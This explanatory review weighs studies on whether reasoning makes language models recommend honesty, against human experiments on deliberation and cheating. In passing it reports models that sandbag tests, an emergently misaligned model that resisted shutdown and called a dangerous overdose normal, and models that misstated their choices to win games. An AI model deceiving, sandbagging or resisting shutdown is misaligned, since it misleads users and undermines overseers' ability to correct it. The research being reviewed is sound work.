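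The text contains some information about how a trace will end. Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the traces that ended in it and only 3% of the others, while random guessing would give about half for both. Its predictions of deception were therefore right about 95% of the time, and its main error was predicting honesty too often. With a cruder cut after the first 1,000 words, it identified 70% to 81% of deceptive endings in three models, though some of those traces had already revealed the decision.

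Text can also affect an answer in ways a reader can't detect. *Prefilling an emergently misaligned model with reasoning traces that produced misaligned answers*, a small experiment on the forum LessWrong, used a model that had become broadly misaligned after training. Simple text classifiers could barely distinguish the traces that had led to misaligned answers from those that had led to acceptable ones. But when the experimenter prefilled the model with the traces and repeated the same questions, 65.2% of the new answers were misaligned with the first group of traces, compared with 54.3% with the second.

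Yuan and colleagues also asked whether reasoning helps different models on the same dilemmas. For each pair of models, they counted the dilemmas on which both switched from a deceptive forced answer to an honest one after reasoning, and divided by the number on which at least one did. The average was 0.17. At that ratio, two models that each improved on 100 dilemmas would have about 29 of them in common. They infer that the improvement depends less on the dilemma than on each model's quirks.

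However, a model can improve only where its forced answer was deceptive, so the overlap will be low if models start out deceptive on different dilemmas. The observed overlap is also higher than chance would produce. If about 20% of forced answers are deceptive, each model can improve on at most a fifth of the dilemmas, and two models that improved on random fifths would have an overlap of only 0.11. So the dilemma itself probably also affects whether a model improves.

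### Three ways to disturb an answer

The researchers tested stability by disturbing the models in three ways:

- They paraphrased the dilemma, changing the wording, the punctuation and the order of the options.
- They resampled the reasoning, drawing five traces for each dilemma and comparing the first recommendation with the other four.
- They added random noise to the hidden states at one layer for every token the model wrote. The noise was 2% as large as the last token's vector.

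Each disturbance flipped deceptive answers to honest ones more often than the reverse. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) found a similar fragility in models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. In their paper, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, adding noise to the models' weights improved their scores.

But for resampling, the same asymmetry follows from arithmetic whenever deceptive answers are less common than honest ones. The table illustrates this with invented results for 1,000 pairs of traces, with 80% of answers honest.

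| Invented data | Second answer honest | Second answer deceptive | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer honest | 700 | 100 | 12.5% |
| First answer deceptive | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The two traces in each pair come from the same process, so on average an honest answer followed by a deceptive one must be as common as the reverse. Deceptive answers flip at four times the rate of honest ones here only because there are a quarter as many of them. In a model that mostly recommended deception, honest answers would flip more often and seem more fragile.

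The disturbance in this example also leaves the share of honest answers at 80%, however many times the experimenter repeats it. To make a model more honest, thinking would have to favor flips from deceptive to honest answers even more strongly than this disturbance does. Paraphrasing has much the same problem, since the original wording is just one of many. Noise could cause a real shift because it changes how the network runs, but to test this, experimenters would need to check whether honest answers became more common overall.

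Other studies suggest that uncertain answers change more easily, whatever their content. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four chat models judged 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. The more a model's verdicts varied when the same question was repeated, the more often rewording changed them (correlations of 0.37 to 0.71). Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most easily.

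Refusal shows a similar pattern. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the amount of randomness. Each model was less consistent on the requests it answered more often (correlations of −0.47 to −0.70). The models refused 78.5% to 92.5% of the time, so compliance was the rarer answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, perhaps because the model had no clear rule for them.

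### A larger region for honesty

Yuan and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the geometry of the model's hidden states, where honesty occupies the larger region and deception occupies smaller regions that are easier to leave.

In one test, researchers made the smallest Gemma model give an answer after every sentence of its reasoning traces. They used equal numbers of cases where reasoning had changed the answer from honest to deceptive and from deceptive to honest, which is fairer than comparing a common answer with a rare one. The model held honest answers for longer stretches than deceptive ones. But among the answers it eventually abandoned, honest and deceptive stretches were about equally short. If deceptive regions were easier to leave, the abandoned deceptive stretches should probably have been shorter.

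In a more direct test, the researchers took the final hidden states from two traces that had recommended the same option. They moved from one state to the other in small steps and checked whether the model still favoured that option at each step. If it didn't, that suggests a gap in the region of hidden states where the model favours the option. The table gives the share of paths on which the model favoured the option at every step.

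| Model | Honest, no noise | Deceptive, no noise | Honest, with noise | Deceptive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |

Deceptive regions have clear gaps in Olmo and the larger Gemma model, but the differences in the other two models are small enough to be due to chance. Deceptive states were also less alike than honest ones in Olmo and the larger Gemma model. If deceptive states all sat in one small region, they would be more alike, so the researchers picture several separate regions.

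Reasoning increased honesty in all these model families, so the gaps may not cause the increase. If they did, models with more gaps should gain more from reasoning. A test of this would ideally account for how honest each model was at the start.

### Whether thinking works the same way

The disturbances are real interventions, but they show only that some answers are easy to change. Thinking could change the same answers in a different way, for example by introducing a consideration that the forced answer left out.

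Some of the study's results fit the disturbance account poorly. Noise had no significant effect on forced answers, except in one model on one set of dilemmas. Yuan and colleagues suspect that adding noise once is too little and that it has to build up over many tokens. The request to reason was also often enough to flip an answer to honesty before the model had written any reasoning. Movement through the space of hidden states during reasoning can't explain those cases, so the instruction itself must have changed the answer, perhaps because models associate deliberation with careful, principled advice.

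Even the difference between 1 and 64 sentences of reasoning may come partly from the wording of the prompt, as may differences between effort settings. The models usually reached their final answer long before they stopped writing, much as Ri and colleagues found for refusal.

The models also tended to pick whichever option came last, and longer reasoning generally weakened this tendency. Reasoning increased honesty more when the deceptive option came last, so the order probably caused some of the unstable deceptive answers. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning usually increased honesty with either order.

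A better test would keep the prompt fixed and replace the model's reasoning with neutral text of the same length. If movement alone favours honesty, the neutral text should also make honest answers more common. If only reasoning about the dilemma has this effect, the content of the reasoning matters more than the geometric account suggests.

### Recommending a lie and telling one

The models in this study recommend what a person in a story should do rather than deceiving anyone themselves, and the researchers decide which option counts as deceptive. In one dilemma, a babysitter has given a chicken sandwich to a hungry child whose parents are strict vegetarians. The parents find the wrapper and ask who ate it. Gemma recommended that the babysitter take the blame, partly to protect the child. The researchers classify this as deception, and the honest option reveals that the child ate the sandwich.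 Recommending honesty more often therefore doesn't always mean giving kinder or safer answers.

Newer models may also give fewer unstable answers. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models on 100 moral questions, most of them not about honesty, and compared their verdicts after light thinking with their verdicts after little or none. Thinking changed the verdict on 1% of questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Every model gave consistent verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. However, Claude wrote an average of only 33 thinking tokens, so thinking had little chance to change its verdicts.

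Reasoning may be associated with less honesty when models can gain by misleading someone. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play simple two-player games. The model chose A or B, then sent a message to the other player, who chose next. In a competitive game, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small misstated their own choice substantially more often than the versions without reasoning training. All four reasoning models in the study also wrote longer reasoning traces before misleading messages than before honest ones.

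Taylor and Bergen call this evidence correlational. The reasoning versions had more training, and a trace may be longer because the choice was harder. Bluffing is also good strategy in such a game. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model that recommends honesty to others will be honest when it has something to win.

### Models told to lie

If honesty is a stable default, going against it might take more reasoning. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (October 2026) fits this idea. In it, Morales, Dominik and colleagues asked three open-weight models 210 multiple-choice questions, each many times. In the system prompt, they told the model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter" who answers without regard for the truth.

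| Model | Fewer reasoning tokens as truth-teller than as liar | False answers as liar | Correct answers as "bullshitter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10% | 96.3% | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51% | 97.3% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 68% | 97.5% | 41.2% |

Gemma also skipped reasoning altogether in 28.4% of its answers as a truth-teller, but in only 5.8% as a liar.

Several explanations fit these results. Lying may take more text because the model has to find the right answer, reject it, and then choose among three wrong ones. In some traces, the model compared the wrong answers to find the most convincing one. It may also need more text to work out what an unusual role requires, or to reconcile the role with its training to be honest. Only the last explanation depends on the model being honest by default.

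The "bullshitter" role was meant to help separate these explanations. Morales and colleagues expected it to take the fewest tokens, since the model wouldn't need to keep track of the truth. Instead it took more tokens than telling the truth in all three models, about as many as lying in Gemma and gpt-oss, and 29% more than lying in Qwen. This suggests that much of the extra reasoning goes into interpreting the role. The test was flawed, though, because the model was also instructed to think carefully, which conflicts with not caring about the truth.

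If each question had only two options, the model would not have to choose among lies. Giving it an equally unusual but truthful role, such as someone who answers in an odd format, would show how much of the effect comes from playing a role.

The study also varies the instruction and only measures the length of the reasoning, so it can't show that longer reasoning causes honesty. When given a one-sentence instruction to lie, the models reasoned longer and still lied at least 96% of the time, so the instruction was enough to overcome any tendency toward honesty.

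### When the stable answer is harmful

The stable answer can be a harmful one. If a model has a harmful default, disturbances should change its answers from honest to deceptive more often than the relative frequency of the two kinds of answer explains, and longer thinking should make the model less honest.

In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) made a model that might have such a default. They trained Qwen3-32B on subtly harmful medical advice with thinking off, then tested it with thinking on. Thinking did not restore the original model's behaviour. The trained model resisted shutdown 10% of the time, compared with 0% before the training, and gave many more false answers to questions about common misconceptions. It was also more deceptive when pressured to lie, while a version trained on correct advice was less deceptive than the original.

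This matches the account's prediction, but the models compared had different training and all of them were thinking, so the comparison doesn't show that thinking made the harmful model worse. That model also still had the correct information. In its usual role as an assistant, it answered that taking five sleeping pills at once was normal, but it identified the danger when the researchers gave it a different, honest persona. Its default behaviour may therefore be specific to the assistant role rather than a property of the whole network.

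The distilled DeepSeek models may also drift towards a harmful default, because they complied with far more harmful requests after their usual reasoning than with no reasoning. But Jiang and colleagues made the same models somewhat safer by forcing them to think for even longer. Simple drift would have made them less safe or left them unchanged.

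## Experiments on whether deliberation makes people more ethical

Psychologists and economists have studied whether deliberation makes people more ethical for more than a decade, with mixed results. Deliberation made people more selfish in some experiments and less selfish in others, and other laboratories largely failed to find two of the best-known effects. These results don't support the simple contrast drawn by Yuan and colleagues, who reported that reasoning makes models recommend honesty more often, while people "tend to become less honest given time to deliberate".

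### Intuition and deliberation

Most of this research builds on dual-process theory, in which decisions come from a competition between fast, automatic processing (intuition) and slow, controlled processing (deliberation). Either process could be the more ethical one under this theory. Deliberation could make people more ethical by restraining selfish intuitions, or less ethical by giving them time to work out what they would lose by acting on decent ones.

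Researchers can't switch deliberation off, so they make it harder or easier:

- Under time pressure, people must decide before a deadline, often ten seconds.
- Under forced delay, they must wait at least that long and are usually told to think carefully.
- Under mental load, they have to remember something, such as a string of letters, while they decide.
- Researchers can also instruct people to rely on intuition, or to think about a particular consideration first.

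Older studies often tired people with a demanding task, on the theory that self-control runs out with use. In their review *The science of honesty*, Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) call this method highly controversial. The other methods also affect more than deliberation. A deadline can cause stress, and an instruction to think carefully may suggest to people that the researchers expect principled behaviour.

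### Cooperation under time pressure

In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak asked whether people cooperate by intuition and become selfish on reflection. Their explanation, the social heuristics hypothesis, is that people develop a habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, where others return favours and remember who didn't cooperate. The habit loses them money in a one-off anonymous game, and deliberation lets them notice this.

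In one game, each of four players receives $4 and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits evenly. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $8, but a player who keeps the $4 while the others contribute everything ends up with $10. When students played this game in an experiment, those who decided within ten seconds contributed 15 percentage points more of their money than those who waited at least ten seconds.

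However, about half of the participants told to decide quickly missed the deadline, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Critics objected that this can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that half of all people decide quickly and contribute 80% of their money, while the other half decide slowly and contribute 50%, whatever the instructions. Under time pressure, only the quick people meet the deadline, so the average contribution in the analysis is 80%. Under forced delay, nearly everyone complies, so the average is about 65%. The analysis then shows an effect of about 15 points, even though the deadline changed nobody's contribution.

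*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) repeated the student experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people, under a protocol that Rand helped to develop. The main analysis kept everyone, including the 66% of the time-pressure group who missed the deadline and the 7.5% of the delay group who decided too early. The table compares the results with those of the original experiment and of the time-pressure studies in Rand's 2016 meta-analysis. Each figure is contributions under time pressure minus contributions under delay, in percentage points.

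| Study | Everyone included | Only people who obeyed the time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Original student experiment | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Replication in 21 laboratories | −0.4 | 10.4 |
| Rand's meta-analysis, time-pressure studies | 1.3 | 4.3 |

With all participants included, the replication's 95% confidence interval ran from −2.6 to 1.9 points, which rules out an average effect near the original estimate of 8.6. The original interval was much wider, from −1.8 to 19.0, and also included zero.

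Although two thirds of people missed the deadline, it did make people faster. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, decisions took an average of 11 to 16 seconds under time pressure and 22 to 34 seconds under delay. A defender could still object that an experiment in which so many people miss the deadline hardly tests intuition, and Bouwmeester and colleagues accept that including everyone in the analysis can understate an effect. But if the deadline made the people who met it more generous without changing the overall average, it must have made the people who missed it less generous, and nobody has shown that a deadline does this.

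Rand's meta-analysis covered several ways of promoting intuition, including time pressure. The version that Bouwmeester and colleagues cite combined 51 studies with 15,850 people in total. Promoting intuition was associated with more cooperation in games where selfish choices always earn a player more, but the results varied a great deal between studies. According to *Is intuition really cooperative?*, 12 of the 27 studies in the meta-analysis that manipulated decision time came from research groups independent of Rand's, and none of these 12 found that time pressure increased cooperation. That paper's own experiment, designed so that most people would meet the deadline, did find an increase. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* found no significant effect.

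A ten-second limit may also be too long to isolate intuition, especially when people can first read the instructions for as long as they like. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* put the time limit on the instruction screen and found that extreme time pressure made people cooperate less. The fastest reactions may therefore be selfish, and the "intuitive" decisions in other studies may already include some thought.

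The social heuristics hypothesis predicts the effect only for some people. Those who live among uncooperative neighbours shouldn't have developed a habit of cooperating, and those who have played many such games should have unlearned it. Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, tested this with 963 people online, only 7% of whom broke the time limits. Time pressure had no significant effect overall. It raised contributions by about 12 cents out of 40 among people who were new to such games and more trusting than most, but this group was small because only 15% of participants were new. The 21-laboratory replication found no increase among its 2,000 inexperienced participants (−2.2 points), and no sign that trust made the effect larger.

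Rand and Kraft-Todd also changed the game so that contributing paid off for the contributor. Time pressure then made no difference, as the hypothesis predicts. But the result would be the same if time pressure had no effect in any version of the game.

### Lying for money

In a common test of honesty, people roll a die in private and earn more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody can tell whether a particular report is a lie, but honest reports average 3.5 over many rolls, so a higher average shows that some people in the group cheated.

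*Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty* (Abe, 2020) describes researchers' two opposing hypotheses about honesty, which it calls "will" and "grace". Under the will hypothesis, people are automatically tempted to cheat and need self-control to stay honest. Under the grace hypothesis, honesty is automatic and cheating takes effort.

A 2012 study by Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer became standard evidence for the will hypothesis. People who had to report a die roll within seconds cheated more than people with no time limit. The paper's title, *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, includes a second condition that matters as much as time. In earlier work by Shalvi and others, people who rolled once lied little. People who rolled three times, but were supposed to report only the first roll, lied more. They had often seen a higher number on a later roll, and reporting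 that number apparently felt less dishonest than making one up. On this view, people are most likely to be honest when they have time to think and no excuse for lying.

The evidence that having an excuse affects lying has held up better than the evidence that having time does. A meta-analysis with 44,390 participants also found that people reported higher rolls when they rolled several times, although online versions of the task have given mixed results. Two preregistered replications of one of the 2012 time-pressure experiments failed to reproduce its result.

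Evidence for the grace hypothesis includes a meta-analysis of 114 studies in which people responded faster when telling the truth than when lying. In many of these studies, participants lied on instruction and got no reward for it. The results show that lying takes extra effort, but not what people do when they would benefit from a lie.

Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, added a reward. In their first experiment, 40 people each reported 90 die rolls while remembering two, five or eight letters. The more letters they had to remember, the lower the numbers they reported, though the average in every condition stayed above the 3.5 expected from honest reports. But people received the money for a roll only if they also remembered the letter they were asked for. More letters made forgetting more likely, so lying was worth less, and people may have responded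 to that. The second experiment removed this link between memory and payment. Mental load reduced lying in two of the three experiments.

In two studies that Yuan and colleagues cite, one by Capraro in 2017 and one by Capraro and two colleagues in 2019, time pressure also increased honesty in deception games. Shalvi and colleagues point out that this effect appears when people can't immediately see which answer would earn them the most. In the die task, a six obviously pays best. When the profitable lie is harder to find, people in a hurry may tell the truth because they haven't had time to think of another answer. If so, more time would make people better at lying without making them more willing to lie.

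#### Who gets hurt

In a 2019 meta-analysis, Köbis and colleagues tried to reconcile the findings by comparing studies according to who loses when someone cheats. The victim can be abstract, such as a research budget, or concrete, such as another participant. The analysis of how many people lie covered 73 comparisons and 12,711 people. With an abstract victim, promoting intuition made more people lie, with a log odds ratio of 0.38, which multiplies the odds of lying by $e^{0.38}$, or about 1.46. If 30% of people would lie after deliberating, about 39% would lie when relying on intuition. With a concrete victim, promoting intuition had no significant effect. Köbis and colleagues suggest that an intuitive reluctance to hurt someone may cancel out the intuitive appeal of the money.

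The largest body of evidence on lying weighs against the claim that deliberation makes people less honest. A broader meta-analysis, *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2019), doesn't support the claim either. It concludes that intuition favours self-preservation. People intuitively avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially if they might suffer for it themselves) and dislike getting less than others. The meta-analysis does not include a general urge to tell the truth among these intuitions.

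The evidence for the contrast between abstract and concrete victims is weak, however. Many of the studies that Köbis and colleagues combined used disputed methods, such as tiring people out, and journals seem to have published positive results more readily than negative ones. Cheng, Wang and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered test with 764 people in China (*Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, 2026). Participants rolled a die three times on their phones and reported the first roll, either within 13 seconds or with no time limit. For some participants, reporting a higher number left less money for another player. The table shows how many cheated.

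| Victim | Time pressure | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Abstract | 23.0% | 20.4% |

Time pressure had no significant effect on cheating, whether or not the victim was concrete. People cheated somewhat more when the victim was concrete, perhaps because sharing a fixed sum with another player made the task feel like a competition.

This result doesn't refute the meta-analysis. For abstract victims, the estimated odds ratio for time pressure was 1.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.90, which includes 1.46. The time pressure was also mild. People with the deadline took 10.4 seconds on average, against 14.1 for the others, and they rated the pressure only slightly higher (2.65 against 2.39 on a five-point scale). Cheng and colleagues also excluded a third of the 1,151 people they recruited, nearly all for missing data or an unfinished task. If the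 deadline caused some of these dropouts, the comparison could have the same selection problem as the early cooperation studies.

### Habitual cheaters and honest people

The will and grace hypotheses could both be right, for different people. Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020), in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters but cheating in those who are honest*, tested this with 40 people in a brain scanner. Participants looked at pairs of pictures for six seconds and earned money by saying that they had found three differences. Half of the pairs had only one or two differences, so the researchers could tell when someone made a false claim. Participants cheated on 26% of these pairs on average, but some cheated only once or twice and others nearly every time.

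Brain regions associated with cognitive control, the ability to override an automatic response, were more active when frequent cheaters answered honestly than when they cheated. In one of these regions, the left inferior frontal gyrus, more activity correlated with less cheating among frequent cheaters and more cheating among mostly honest people. Speer and colleagues conclude that cognitive control lets people depart from their "moral default", whether that is honesty or cheating.

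According to the coefficients of the study's statistical model, more activity in this region predicted more cheating for the average participant. The relationship reversed only for people who cheated on more than about half of their opportunities, so for most participants, more control was associated with more cheating.

This evidence is correlational, because the researchers measured brain activity without changing it. Some of the "cheating" may also have been honest error. People falsely claimed three differences on 36% of the pairs that had two, but on 16% of the pairs that had one. The researchers think people minded a smaller lie less, but people may sometimes have believed they had seen a third difference.

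A later experiment put some people under stress, which should weaken cognitive control. In *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences in moral default* (Speer, Martinovici and colleagues, 2023), 120 people did the picture task in two halves. Between the halves, a randomly chosen group held a hand in ice water and did hard mental arithmetic in front of an unsympathetic experimenter. The others held a hand in lukewarm water and did easy counting. The analysis left out the most and least honest people, because their behaviour had no room to become more extreme.

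Stress strengthened people's existing tendency to cheat or be honest. It roughly doubled the odds of cheating for someone who had cheated one standard deviation more than average in the first half, and cut the odds by about a quarter for someone one standard deviation below average. These opposite effects were hard to see in the group averages, where cheating rose from 39% to 43% in the stressed group and barely changed in the other group.

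This is the best causal evidence for moral defaults, but it isn't conclusive. The statistical model treats each person's 30 or so choices as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. Stress also has effects other than reducing deliberation. And in an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the opposite pattern. People who described morality as central to their identity cheated more under time pressure, while the others showed no clear change. However, how people describe themselves may be a poor guide to their default.

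Even if people default to honesty or cheating, they may not all override that default through the same process. Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021) reanalysed the scans of the same 40 people in *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*. A classifier using only activity in the control region could tell a cheater's honest choices from an honest person's cheating with 78% accuracy. A cheater may have to resist the money to be honest, while an honest person may have to set aside a wish to feel honest in order to cheat.

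### Thinking about fairness or about money

What people think about can matter more than how long they think. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024), people played a game in which two players each chose to cooperate or to exploit the other. Each could then pay to reduce the other's earnings. The researchers were interested in moral punishment, where someone who cooperated pays to punish a partner who didn't, even though this brings no direct benefit in a one-off game.

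Time pressure reduced moral punishment, and pauses for deliberation increased it. In the third experiment, everyone was asked to deliberate, one group about fairness and the other about their own interests. The group that thought about self-interest punished less, and this difference must come from what the groups deliberated about. An experiment that varies only the time doesn't control what people think about, which may differ between games. That could explain why a delay helps in one study and hurts in another.

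### What the human record supports

There is no good evidence that extra time to think generally makes people less cooperative, and the largest direct test found practically no effect. The evidence on honesty conflicts. Deliberation seems to help people lie when a profitable lie is hard to find. It may help them resist an easy lie that harms nobody in particular, though that finding relies partly on discredited methods. People are more likely to lie when they have a ready excuse, and they differ so much that averages can hide opposite effects.

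People were less honest after deliberating in some deception games, but that doesn't justify a general claim that deliberation makes people less honest. On its own, the 2012 die-rolling study would support the opposite claim just as well, and it hasn't replicated. An AI paper that finds more honesty after reasoning therefore hasn't shown a clear difference between models and people, because people show no single pattern.

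The same caution applies to cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compares cooperation and punishment in models with and without reasoning, including Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude models. Its title adapts that of the 2012 paper by Rand and colleagues and implies that reasoning makes models greedier too. Even if it does, it is doubtful that deliberation does the same to people, because the human effect mostly disappeared in the replication. Models with and without reasoning may also differ in their training, whereas the human experiments randomly assigned people to conditions.

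### Deadlines and token limits

A token limit controls how long a model reasons more exactly than a deadline controls how long a person thinks. People can think while they read the instructions, and they can also miss the deadline, which caused the selection problem. An experimenter can enforce a token limit in every run and give the same model the same request at any limit, instead of comparing quick people with slow ones.

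Time limits on people and token limits on models also restrict different things. A ten-second deadline restricts all of a person's thinking, spoken or not. A token limit restricts only the text a model writes, and the network still processes the whole prompt before the first token. What a person does during a forced delay is invisible and may be nothing, whereas every token in a trace becomes part of the input for the next one. A deadline can also make people anxious, and the ice water experiment suggests that stress alone can change how much they cheat.

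Effort settings are more like the instruction to "carefully consider" a decision than like a deadline. The wording of the setting or the instruction may have an effect separate from that of the added deliberation.

Moral defaults in people don't support the stable-default explanation for models, because the two ideas predict opposite effects. Yuan and colleagues propose that reasoning moves a model towards its default, whereas Speer and colleagues propose that people need deliberate control to depart from their default and fall back on it when control is weak. If models worked like the people in those experiments, longer thinking would make a mostly honest model less honest.
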